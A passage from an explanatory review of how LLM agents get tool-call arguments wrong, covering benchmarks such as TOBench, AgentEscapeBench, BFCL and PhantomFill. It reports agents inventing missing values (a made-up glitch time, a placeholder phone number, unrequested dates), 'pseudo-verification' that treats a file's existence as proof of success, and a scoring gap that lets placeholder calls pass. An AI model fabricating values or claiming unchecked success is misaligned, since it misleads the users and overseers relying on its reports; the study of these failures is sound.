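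A missing-file error can come from the test request rather than the agent. A file tool in the same benchmark could not find `./test_project_root/data/test_file_txt_1.txt`. Fan and colleagues used a language model to generate many of the values in their test requests, and this path looks like one of them. If so, the agent may have correctly copied the path from a request for a file that never existed.

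This may be one reason calls that matched the reference answer still failed. On map tasks, Qwen3-coder scored 78 percent in a comparison with the reference answers, but only 31 percent when Fan and colleagues ran the calls and judged the results. Unreliable services account for some of the gap.

### A check that opens the file

A harness can look up these facts before it runs a call. The Python sketch below checks a PDF page, a video timestamp and a crop box, using `page_count`, `duration` and `image_size` to read the facts from the file. The harness would run this check after the schema check, so the required arguments would already be present and have the right types.

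```python
def check_target(tool, args, workspace):
    path = (workspace / args["path"]).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(workspace):
        return f"{path} is outside {workspace}"
    if not path.is_file():
        return f"{path} does not exist"
```

    if "output_path" in args:
        folder = (workspace / args["output_path"]).parent
        if not folder.is_dir():
            return f"folder {folder} does not exist"

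    if tool == "extract_pages":
        first, last = args["first_page"], args["last_page"]
        count = page_count(path)
        if not 1 <= first <= last <= count:
            return f"asked for pages {first} to {last}; file has {count}"

    elif tool == "export_frame":
        second, length = args["second"], duration(path)
        if not 0 <= second < length:
            return f"asked for second {second}; video lasts {length}"

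    elif tool == "crop":
        x1, y1, x2, y2 = args["crop_box"]
        width, height = image_size(path)
        if not (0 <= x1 < x2 <= width and 0 <= y1 < y2 <= height):
            return f"box does not fit; image is {width} by {height}"

    return None  # no problem found
```

The check starts with the path, because it cannot count the pages of a file that does not exist. It rejects the misspelled `/work/mrach.pdf` and any path outside the agent's workspace. TOBench also confines its agents to their workspace. For an output path, the check can only confirm that the folder exists, because the tool has not created the file yet.

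For the March report, a call with `first_page` 3 and `last_page` 40 now fails with the message "asked for pages 3 to 40; file has 12". The same line of code also rejects a call for pages 5 to 3, which JSON Schema cannot do.

One TOBench task uses a 46.52-second tutorial video. A request for the frame at second 50 would fail, with an error message giving the video's length. In the published run, the agent looked up the length before it requested any frames. An agent that always did this would need the range check less, but harness designers can't assume that every agent will.

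The crop box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels, measured from the top left corner of the image. On a satellite image of 1240 by 980 pixels, the box `[1100, 400, 1300, 600]` extends 60 pixels beyond the right edge, so the crop fails. The error message includes the image's dimensions, which the satellite agent had tried to get from its object detector.

Web addresses are harder to check. The harness can request the page, but a failed request doesn't prove that the address is wrong. The site may be down briefly, or the page may require a login, as some did in the tests by Fan and colleagues. A successful request also proves little, because some sites return an ordinary page with the words "not found" on it. Warning the agent about a failed request makes more sense than blocking the call.

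### Valid values that are still wrong

The check accepts any page, frame or region that exists. If the agent extracts pages 3 to 5 of the May report, every test passes, even if the user meant the printed page numbers and a cover and table of contents make printed page 3 the fifth page of the file. A checker can also confirm that a workbook has a sheet called "2025", but not that the user wanted that sheet instead of "2026".

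Some tools count from zero, such as the PowerPoint tools in TOBench, where the first slide is slide 0. An agent that counts from one gets the slide after the one it wanted. The check can catch this mistake only when the agent wants the last slide, because the number it gives is then out of range.

The published TOBench runs contain several values that exist but are wrong for the task. With the tutorial video, the agent had to save one frame for each of two parts of the lesson. It chose seconds 2 and 22, both well within the video's length, but failed because those frames were the wrong evidence. In another task, the user wanted a picture of a screen with working hours that appeared early in a video. Gemini 3.1 Pro exported 42 frames, one per second, and chose the one at second 40, which showed an unrelated outdoor scene.

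GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake when it had to find when a glitch occurred in a game recording. It looked at the first of nine frames, then made up a time for the glitch and exported the frame at second 0 as the one before the glitch. It also named its report `mc_infinite_diamonds_bug_report.docx`, although the task required `mc_item_duplication_bug_report.docx`. The check would have accepted both arguments, because second 0 and the report's folder both exist.

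Crop boxes can also go wrong when an agent works with several versions of one image. In an example from the satellite agent's instructions, the agent crops a ship with the box `[129, 67, 1042, 409]`, which produces an image 913 pixels wide and 342 high. Suppose the agent then tries to crop an aircraft's tail number, which the object detector had located at `[270, 369, 315, 410]` in the original image. If it mistakenly uses those coordinates on the cropped image, the check catches the error because 410 is more than the image's height of 342. But the detector had also located a building at `[73, 0, 151, 46]` in the original. That box fits inside the cropped image, so the check would accept it and the agent would get part of the ship or its surroundings instead of the building.

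Liu and colleagues discuss the frame at second 40 as a failure to combine sound and video, and the invented glitch as a hallucination. Their class for argument errors therefore leaves out some calls with a wrong timestamp or region, so the stronger models' lower rate of schema mistakes is weak evidence of how often they choose the wrong part of a file.

Some range errors also go unreported because the tool accepts them. In a TOBench task for a hotel, an agent had to put a logo at the bottom of a slide. It set the logo's top edge to 7.5, and the tool returned a message that the image had been added. If the units are inches and the slide has PowerPoint's usual height of 7.5 inches, the whole logo is below the slide. Detecting this would require reading the slide's height. The agent finished by extracting the slide's text, listing its elements and checking that the file was in the folder. It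 never looked at the slide, and the task failed with overlapping elements and formatting errors.

Liu and colleagues call this "pseudo-verification". The agent confirms that a file exists or has the right dimensions and takes that as proof that the content is right. Finding the wrong frame or the missing logo requires looking at the result and comparing it with the request.

### Searching logs for the word "error"

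TOBench has a class for false alarms, which occur when a search of the logs for the word "error" matches text that doesn't report one. For example, a successful tool call may return `error: null`, meaning that there was no error, or a file name may contain the word. Counting these matches would inflate an agent's error count.

The search also misses real failures because several of the messages collected by Fan and colleagues, including the one about invalid coordinates, don't contain the word. The table shows how a simple text search would treat a few results.

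| Text in the log | Search finds it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `"error": null` | Yes | The call succeeded |
| `Saved error_codes.pdf` | Yes | The call succeeded |
| `The range of input latitude and longitude is invalid` | No | The service rejected the arguments |
| `The specified resource does not exist` | No | The call pointed to nothing |
| `"data": []` | No | Either there was nothing to find or the search terms were wrong |
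| `assets/code_example.png` | No | The tool saved the wrong video frame |

Reading the fields of each result is more reliable than searching its text. The satellite agent's failed calls have `isError` set to `true`, the standard MCP mark for a failed call. But a server can report both success and failure in the same response. Fan and colleagues found responses with the web status code 200, which means success, whose contents included `"success": false` and a message that the service could not find an address. A program that reads only the status code would count such calls as successful, so Fan and colleagues used a language model to judge each response.

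Even a correct count of failed calls doesn't give the number of argument errors, because some calls fail for reasons the agent did not cause. TOBench separates out these failures, which include outages at outside services and faults in the MCP server. For example, a log can show both a timeout and a request for page 40 as failed calls, but only the page request is the agent's mistake.

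## Missing arguments: the AgentEscapeBench tasks and unclear requests

A schema check is enough to find a missing argument, but agents leave arguments out for two different reasons. Sometimes the agent has the value, or could get it from a tool, and doesn't include it. At other times the user never gave the value, and the agent should ask for it or look it up instead of making one up.

### Values the agent left out

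*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in text-based escape rooms, where there is no user to ask. The agent can inspect an object to read its description, or call a tool, and one tool's output is often another tool's input. In one room, the agent removes hidden characters from a passphrase, uses it to open an encrypted zip file, finds a map inside, and uses another tool to compute the shortest path on it. At least one person solved each of the 270 rooms, so an agent can find every value it needs.

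The difficulty level is the number of tools and items in the room: 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. At level 20, people solved 82 percent of the rooms, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 71 percent and MiniMax-M2 solved 5 percent.

A server runs the calls and returns feedback in a fixed format. Guo and colleagues used that feedback to sort failed calls into eight classes, such as wrong data types, malformed calls and calls to tools that do not exist. A call counts as missing a required argument if the server reports that some or all arguments are absent. A call to the zip tool that names the file but gives no password would fall in this class. This sorting is more dependable than searching ordinary logs because the benchmark's designers also wrote the error messages.

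Claude Opus 4.6 made between 0.0 and 0.3 of these errors per task on levels 5 to 20, and GPT-5.4 made between 0.2 and 1.1. MiniMax-M2 reached 13.4 at level 20, and GPT-5, an older model, reached 8.7 at level 10.

Counts of missing arguments per task are hard to compare, because harder rooms take more calls and each call is another chance to omit an argument. An agent that omits the same password in five attempts also adds five to its count. Dividing by the average number of calls per task corrects for the number of calls but not for repeated errors.

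| Model | Level | Missing arguments per task | Calls per task | Missing arguments per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 5 | 0.2 | 20.3 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 20 | 13.4 | 151.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 8.7 | 61.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 10.9 | 120.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 1.1 | 213.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 0.3 | 101.2 | 0.3 |

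The true rates are probably higher, since the call totals appear to include inspections, which can't produce this error. Even so, GPT-5.4's rate per call falls by about two thirds from level 5 to level 20, while its count per task rises about fivefold. MiniMax-M2 gets worse on longer tasks by both measures.

Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 lose track of parameters as schemas become more complex. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-5 well, because its rate was already 12.5 per 100 calls in the smallest rooms. GPT-5 was also the only model that regularly sent malformed calls, so the benchmark's call format may have caused some of its errors.

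Some of the omitted values were probably ones the agent did not have yet. At level 20, 36 percent of MiniMax-M2's calls to tools that depend on other tools came before those tools had returned their results. For Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro the figure was 45 percent, yet it made only 1.3 missing-argument errors per task, so it must usually have filled in some value anyway. Guo and colleagues also tried to trace arguments back to earlier results. For the weaker models at level 20, they succeeded in fewer than a fifth of these dependent calls. The other calls contained guesses or outputs from the wrong tool.

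### Values the user never gave

In an ordinary conversation, the agent can also ask the user. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this, NoisyToolBench, in *Learning to Ask*. They had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 web services, then picked out those that an agent could not carry out as written. Of these, 56 percent lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. The rest contained errors, had several possible meanings or went beyond what the tool could do.

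To build the benchmark, Wang and colleagues took 200 clear requests and introduced the same four problems by hand. They recorded the question the agent should ask and the answer it would get. Models tended to fill in the missing argument themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to language models learning by predicting the next word, but they did not test that explanation.

With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o asked the expected question on 52 percent of the requests that lacked information, and the reasoning model o3-mini never asked it. Prompting the models to check for missing details before each call raised these figures to 90 and 78 percent. o3-mini then made the right calls in 54 percent of tasks, up from 16 percent. These models are now out of date, but the size of the gain shows that a model that rarely asks may still be able to recognise when information is missing.

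Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) report in *StateAlign* that when a required value was missing, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, noted this in its reasoning in 95 percent of its responses but asked the user for the value in only 65 percent. In one case, the user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but had not given a phone number. The model concluded in its reasoning that it should ask for the number, but then called the tool with `+1234567890`.

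### Recent models on BFCL and other tests

BFCL has 200 conversations for this situation, in which one of the user's messages lacks a required value and the user's next message supplies it. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how many of these conversations included a question from the model and compared that with BFCL's own pass rate.

| Model | Asked a question (%) | Passed (%) |
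|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0 | 45.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 |

xLAM-2-70b, a specialised tool-calling model, asked the fewest questions and passed most often. BFCL's scoring suits it. When the scorer compares states in these conversations, it skips any turn where the model should make no call. A model can therefore send a placeholder such as `my_token`, get the real value in the next message, repeat the call and pass.

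A model that guesses a missing argument fails the task only if the guess leaves a lasting change. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company to a stock watchlist without naming it, and the model adds Apple. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds that too, but Apple stays on the list.

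The figures for asking also need careful interpretation, because Zhao and colleagues used a program that looks for typical phrases anywhere in the conversation, so a question about something else would count. A model that didn't ask didn't necessarily make anything up. GPT-5.4 looks much better on another benchmark, τ²-bench, where a simulated customer holds back information until the agent asks for it. Both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 asked a question in all 36 of these tasks, although a customer-service conversation gives an agent many occasions to ask questions.

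How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, so a single figure for GPT-5.4 is a poor guide to how often a product built on it will ask.

For the models of autumn 2026, the available numbers come from broader tasks in which agents operate a computer for users who leave some of their requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, according to *PersonaCUABench* (2026). No other model asked in more than 5 percent. Unlike a missing required argument, though, an unstated preference often doesn't prevent an agent from finishing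 the task.

Models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware do worse on the narrower task. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) gave nine such models 174 requests for biomedical software, each with one required value left out. The models invented the missing value in up to 62.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and its settings. The configuration with the best overall accuracy still invented it in 27.6 percent.

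### How a required field hides the gap

Suppose a user writes "Book me a flight from Boston to Denver" and gives no date. The booking tool's schema lists only the two airports as required, and the booking service rejects any request without a date. A careless agent sends this:

```json
{ "origin": "BOS", "destination": "DEN" }
```

The service returns an error, and anyone who reads the log can see what is missing. To avoid such failed calls, the developer adds `date` to the `required` list. The same careless agent now has to write a date to get its call through:

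```json
{ "origin": "BOS", "destination": "DEN", "date": "2026-12-18" }
```

The call passes the schema check, and the service books the user a ticket for a day they never chose. A careful agent would ask for the date under either schema. The required field in the first schema matters only when the agent doesn't ask, because the call then produces an error instead of a booking.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how strongly a form can push a model to invent information. He showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting, varying only the format of the answer. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of trials when it answered in free text, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a JSON form with required fields. It never invented one when every field also allowed an answer such as `insufficient_evidence`.

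In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that had not been transcribed. It invented a value for the customer's mood, an `enum` field, in all 20 trials, but never invented a quotation from the customer, because that field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

Not every model followed this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form about the post in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation instead, which a program expecting JSON would treat as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction in 98 percent of trials even in free text, so the form can't explain that result. Usman's models also had no tool to call and no user to question. An agent with a booking tool can ask the user for missing details, so his 100 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would invent a flight date.

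Still, schema checks catch few of the errors that remain in strong models. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited seven frontier models and found that only 2.1 percent of failed calls violated the schema. The others had the right form but a wrong value. The models probably misread many of those values or copied them from the wrong place rather than inventing them.

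One remedy is to keep the field required but let it be empty. The developer can allow `null` for the date, as OpenAI's strict mode does for optional parameters, say in the description that `null` means "the user gave no date", and have the harness ask the user whenever it appears. The model may still invent a value, though. With an escape option in every field, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reaction in 9 percent of Usman's trials, Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent, and the nine open models in 60 to 100 percent.

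In Tzanis and Klontzas's system, ordinary code collects the possible values for each argument from the request and the schema, and a model picks one of them or "not specified" rather than generating a value. If a required value is missing, the code shows the user a fixed prompt with the argument's name and description. This worked as intended on 86 to 94 percent of the 174 incomplete requests, depending on the model. The failures included two to six cases per model in which it chose a value that the user had given for something else.

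A model can write "UNKNOWN" in a free-text field, but that is honest only if a person reads it. Usman does not count such a disclaimer as an invention, but *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, counts placeholders like "UNKNOWN" and "N/A" in tool calls as fabricated, even if the tool returns a correct result. The stricter rule makes sense for a booking, where the service might print "UNKNOWN" on the ticket as the passenger's name.

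### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked about everything would never need to invent a value, but nobody would want to use it, because each unnecessary question takes up the user's time and delays the task. A benchmark made up only of incomplete requests can't detect unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asks gets a perfect score.

NoisyToolBench addresses the problem by counting repeated or irrelevant questions. With the prompt that encouraged asking, GPT-4 averaged 0.16 such questions per incomplete request. Gemini 1.5, in a setup that explored many possible sequences of calls, averaged 5.34. A more direct method mixes complete and incomplete requests and scores the decision to ask on both. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague requests at similar rates can differ a good deal in how often they decide correctly overall. *When and How Should an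 Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses ordinary trivia questions as the complete requests, and its trained model asked for clarification on 5.6 percent of one set and 9.4 percent of another.

The content of the question matters too. Of the 609 questions asked across all models in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24 percent were about something the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already said. The rest were unrelated to any requirement. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives an agent full marks only for clear questions about every withheld value, and deducts marks for awkward, partial or vague ones.

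Huang and colleagues estimate what the questions are worth. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for clarification in a run and 0 if it didn't, and let $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded without a reply and 0 if it failed. $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. If the user's answer restored everything that was missing, the average gain would be

$$
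g = E[\,C \times (F - J)\,]
$$

Suppose an agent asks a question in 30 of 100 runs, and those runs succeed 10 percent of the time without an answer and 70 percent with complete instructions. The gain is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. If it asks in 60 runs that would have succeeded just as often without an answer, the gain is zero. The formula leaves out the user's time, so it can be used to identify useless questions but not to tell whether they annoyed the user.

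It also depends on the user answering fully and correctly, which simulated users don't always do. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9 percent of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

Some grading rules favour agents that ask needless questions. If a user asks for a flight "home" and the conversation already contains their address, a sensible agent works out the airport without asking. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026) allow values inferred from context but also require the judge to check whether the user explicitly stated each one. A judge that follows the second instruction literally would fail this agent and pass one that asked.

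Zhao and colleagues tested a program that stops an agent from guessing. It looked for calls to unavailable tools and calls with values that the model had not been given. One version acted only on the turn where the tool or value was missing, and replaced the suspect call with a fixed reply that declined to act. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the missing-value conversations rose from 41.5 to 52.0 percent, but this version required knowing in advance which turn that was. The other version acted on the first suspect call anywhere in the conversation and told the model to respond without a tool. Pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the five open models, at most 49 percent of these interruptions came at the right turn, and the others came at turns where the task required a tool call.

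## What causes wrong arguments: an experiment that altered documentation and requests

Error counts show which mistakes agents make, but not what causes them. A model can take a value from the tool's documentation, the user's request or the result of an earlier call, and any of these can lead to a wrong argument. Xiong and colleagues, who derived their five error classes from ToolLLaMA's logs, altered each source in turn and recorded how the arguments changed.

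One of their examples shows how the classes differ. A user asks for auto-complete suggestions for "Bonds" in Australia, and the correct arguments are these:

```json
{ "q": "Bonds", "region": "AU" }
```

If the agent writes `query` instead of `q`, it has hallucinated a name. Giving the region as "Australia" is a specification mismatch, because the tool requires an abbreviation. Giving it as "US" is a task deviation, because the tool accepts the value but returns suggestions for the wrong country. Leaving out the region is missing information, and adding an optional limit the user never mentioned is redundant information.

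Three annotators developed these classes by reading the logs and revising their labels together until their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Because they revised until they reached that figure, it shows that they shared a set of definitions, but another team reading the same logs might have defined the classes differently.

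### The fifteen alterations

The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2, all from 2024 or earlier. For each model, the researchers collected 600 runs on requests from ToolBench, a large set of tasks for web services, and on extra requests written by GPT-4. They left out requests that no tool could fulfil and tools that take no arguments. They then repeated the 600 runs under each of 15 alterations, for a total of 9,000 altered runs per model.

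- **Documentation:** remove the descriptions of required parameters, remove the usage examples, replace descriptions with those of unrelated tools, state wrong data types, swap the descriptions of two parameters, or change the order of the parameters.
- **Request:** remove the first detail, remove the last detail, rephrase the details in a complicated way, or add distracting information that resembles them.
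- **Tool results:** replace field names with meaningless ones such as `Object_1`, put `ID_` in front of identifiers, rewrite field names in camel case (`pageCount`), rewrite them with underscores (`page_count`), or break the JSON format.

The model's original, correct run is the standard. If the arguments in the altered run show none of the five kinds of failure when compared with it, the run passes. The failure rate is

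$$
FR = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}
$$

where $N_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of runs that pass and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of runs. Xiong and colleagues report a separate rate for each kind of failure, so a rate of 23.17 percent for specification mismatch means 139 of 600 runs. One run can count towards several rates.

The table gives the rates of task deviation for eight of the alterations, in percent.

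| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result: field names in camel case | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Result: broken JSON | 19.2 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Documentation: two descriptions swapped | 21.5 | 19.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Documentation: descriptions of unrelated tools | 27.8 | 26.0 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| Documentation: wrong data types | 46.0 | 49.0 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
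| Request: details rephrased | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Request: first detail removed | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Request: last detail removed | 58.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 55.2 |

These rates are hard to interpret on their own because the researchers don't report a second run with nothing altered. The camel-case row is a rough substitute, since changing `page_count` to `pageCount` removes no information. The two GPT models still deviated from their original calls in about a fifth of runs. Most of that is probably ordinary variation, because a model can make a different but equally reasonable call the second time. The effect of an alteration is therefore closer to the difference between its rate and the camel-case rate than to its full rate.

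### Wrong data types in the documentation

Stating the wrong data types raised specification mismatch to between 20.5 and 24.0 percent in all four models. No other alteration brought it above 7.3 percent.

It is less clear that the models did anything wrong. Suppose the documentation of the PDF tool lists `first_page` as a string, while the tool's code still requires an integer. A model that follows the documentation and writes `"3"` fails the comparison because the original run has `3`, while a model that ignores the documentation and writes `3` passes.

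The similarity scores fit this explanation. For task deviations and specification mismatches together, Xiong and colleagues measured how often the failed call's text was still very close to the original, which they defined as a score above 0.8 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of text overlap. With wrong types, this was true of 58 percent of Qwen2.5-Plus's failures and 29 to 36 percent of the other models' failures. When they removed a detail from the request, the figure was never above 12 percent. So a good part of the failures with wrong types may be the right value in the wrong form.

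These errors do harm even if the documentation is at fault. The paper's measure of success on individual calls fell by 9 to 15 points compared with the camel-case runs. Task deviation also rose steeply in three of the models, perhaps because some values can't be converted. If the documentation lists `region` as an integer, a model has no correct way to write "AU", so it has to make up a number or disregard the documentation.

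A schema check doesn't help when the schema itself is wrong. A harness that enforces it rejects the correct `3` and accepts the incorrect `"3"`, and constrained decoding would force every model to write the incorrect form. The check has to match the tool's actual behavior, which a developer can find out by writing test calls from the schema and running them.

Faulty documentation occurs in practice. In a survey of people who work with MCP, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that 64.5 percent had encountered documentation faults, though that class may cover more than the descriptions a model reads. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), which examined 833 discussions of faults in 473 code repositories, lists schema compatibility among the areas where faults are frequent. Neither finding measures how often a tool's documentation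 gives the wrong type, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many calls fail for this reason.

Wrong descriptions did less harm than wrong types. In three of the models, swapping two parameters' descriptions barely changed the rate of task deviation, and even using descriptions of unrelated tools raised it by only 5 to 9 points. This is probably because every documentation alteration left the parameters' names unchanged, so a model could still infer what belonged in a parameter from a name like `first_page`. ToolLLaMA-v2 depended more on the descriptions, and its rate rose by 18 points with the unrelated ones.

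Removing the descriptions of required parameters instead led two models to leave out needed information more often. ToolLLaMA-v2 did so in 22.2 percent of runs, compared with 0.8 percent in the camel-case runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 15.3 percent, compared with 5.2 percent. Qwen2.5-Plus was more sensitive to the loss of the usage examples, which raised its task deviation to 17.8 percent.

### Details removed from the request

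Removing one detail from the user's request had the largest effect. Task deviation then ranged from 42 to 59 percent, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models make up values for the missing detail.

That is plausible, but the failure rate does not measure it. Suppose the request for pages 3 to 5 of the March report loses its first page number. The original call has `first_page` set to 3, but the altered request no longer includes that number. A model can match the original only by luck or by finding the number somewhere else. Any other value counts as a deviation, including page 1, which might be a sensible reading of "up to page 5". The experiment used single requests with no user to answer questions, so it also gave no credit for asking.

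Some models recovered the missing detail. When a request that mentioned "Japanese language (ja)" lost the code `ja`, the language's name remained, and the agent filled in the code correctly. In other runs, the agent called another tool to look up what was missing. These runs passed, so the rates of 42 to 59 percent depend partly on how many of the removed details were recoverable, which the researchers don't report.

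The errors look less serious by a second measure, task accuracy. Xiong and colleagues added it to reflect real-world success, although they don't explain how they scored it. ToolLLaMA-v2 deviated from its original arguments in 55 percent of runs with a removed detail, yet its task accuracy was about 94 percent. This makes sense if the scorer judged the answers against the shortened request, because results for another country would satisfy a request that no longer mentioned Australia. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped more, to 67 to 70 percent, compared with 85 percent in the camel-case runs.

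The rephrased requests are a fairer test of the models because they still contain the information, in a more complicated form. Task deviation was 8 to 16 points higher than in the camel-case runs. This effect is much smaller than that of removing a detail, but a better model could avoid it.

### Invented names

Across all the alterations, the highest rate of hallucinated parameter names was 3.7 percent, for Qwen2.5-Plus. GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.17 percent, or one run in 600. Because the rate hardly changed with the input, Xiong and colleagues conclude that invented names come from the models' own limitations and suggest further training as the remedy.

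The evidence for this is thin because none of the six documentation alterations removed or changed a parameter's name, the most obvious way documentation could cause the mistake. If a developer renames `query` to `q` in the code and forgets to update the documentation, any model that reads it will use the wrong name. The stable rate shows only that wrong types, poor descriptions and incomplete requests do not lead models to invent names when the documentation lists the right ones.

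### Redundant optional arguments

Redundant information, such as restricting the job search to the United States, was most common when GPT-3.5 Turbo had no descriptions of the required parameters, at a rate of 12.5 percent. ToolLLaMA-v2's rate was 9.2 percent when only the order of the parameters changed, compared with 0.7 percent in the camel-case runs.

Some redundant arguments are harmless. If a search tool returns ten results by default, setting the limit to ten changes nothing, but the comparison with the original run would still count it. Redundant information can also be hard to distinguish from other kinds of error. In another example from Xiong and colleagues, a user wants the first three articles on dark matter from a scientific archive, and the agent fills the optional `id_list` parameter with `"0,1,2,3"`. The user never mentioned identifiers, so this could be redundant information,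 but the researchers classify it as task deviation. The archive rejected the call because 0 is not a valid article identifier.

The harmful cases are hard to detect because a filter produces a normal result with fewer items. When a search returns nothing, a harness could repeat it without the optional arguments that have no basis in the request. If the second search finds something, one of those arguments probably caused the empty result. This is safe only for tools that just read data, because repeating an action such as a payment could carry it out twice.

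### Broken results, and failures that occur together

Altering the tool results changed the arguments least, but many of the altered runs may have had no later call to affect. A model reads a result only after its first call, and ToolBench includes requests that need only one tool. Putting `ID_` in front of every identifier should disrupt any call that copies an identifier from an earlier result, but it hardly raised the rate of task deviation in any model, which suggests that few runs involved such copying.

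Breaking the JSON did more damage to the final outcome than to the arguments. The alteration is tiny. It deletes the last character of the result, usually a closing bracket, and adds three dots:

```text
{"name": "Alex", "gender": "male"...
```

This alteration leaves all the data in place, but GPT-4o-mini's task accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with 85 percent in the camel-case runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell to 61 percent, compared with 77 percent. GPT-4o-mini's rate of task deviation was the lowest of its 15 conditions, though its specification mismatches rose to 7.3 percent. Perhaps the models treated the dots as a sign that the result was incomplete. Harnesses often cut off long results similarly, so agents encounter something like this alteration in ordinary use.

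Failed runs often had several kinds of failure at once. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a transfer effect, in which one mistake leads to another. Task deviation made up 72 percent of the failures that occurred alongside redundant information, 57 percent of those alongside missing information and 54 percent of those alongside specification mismatch.

Most of this pattern would appear even if no failure caused another. Task deviation makes up about 60 percent of all recorded failures, based on the sum of the published rates for all models and alterations, so any other failure is likely to occur in the same run as a task deviation. Only the 72 percent for redundant information is clearly above 60 percent. An unrequested filter could well lead to a further mistake, since the agent then chooses its next arguments from a narrower set of results, but a count of failures in the same run can't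 establish that.

### Correct documentation that changes

A newer benchmark, *MCPEvol-Bench*, looks at documentation that is accurate but keeps changing. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first examined 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. The most common changes included reworded tool descriptions, new tools and new optional parameters.

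To test how such changes affect agents, the researchers took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code. In each round, Claude picked one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, tightening a parameter's limits or rewording a description. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test calls for the changed tool, including some with missing fields and wrong types that the tool should reject. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. DeepSeek-Chat scored each run from 1 to 10 on how far it fulfilled the task.

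| Model | Original | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 |

GPT-5.4 lost 13.7 percent of its score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4 percent, while Opus 4.6 lost only about 5 percent. These models are all older than the leading ones of autumn 2026. Some weaker models scored no worse on the changed servers, which Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute to those models failing most of the tasks anyway.

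In the standard setup, each run starts with the current tool descriptions and no memory of the earlier version, so the agent has nothing to adapt from. The researchers nevertheless interpret the losses as a failure to adapt. A simpler explanation is that the tasks suit the servers they were written for. The researchers generated the tasks from the original tools and kept those that worked in trial runs, so any change to the tools could make the tasks suit them less well.

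The paper's own check on real servers is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on 86 of the tasks run on genuine past versions, lower than its 7.56 on the current versions. If updates made tools harder to use, the older servers should have been easier, although they may also have had bugs or lacked features that the tasks needed.

The breakdown of faulty runs by GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models is more useful for understanding argument errors. A language model assigned each faulty run to one of six classes according to its earliest cause. Two of the classes concern arguments, divided much as in the Gecko study. Syntax errors break the tool's schema, while semantic errors fit the schema but have a wrong value.

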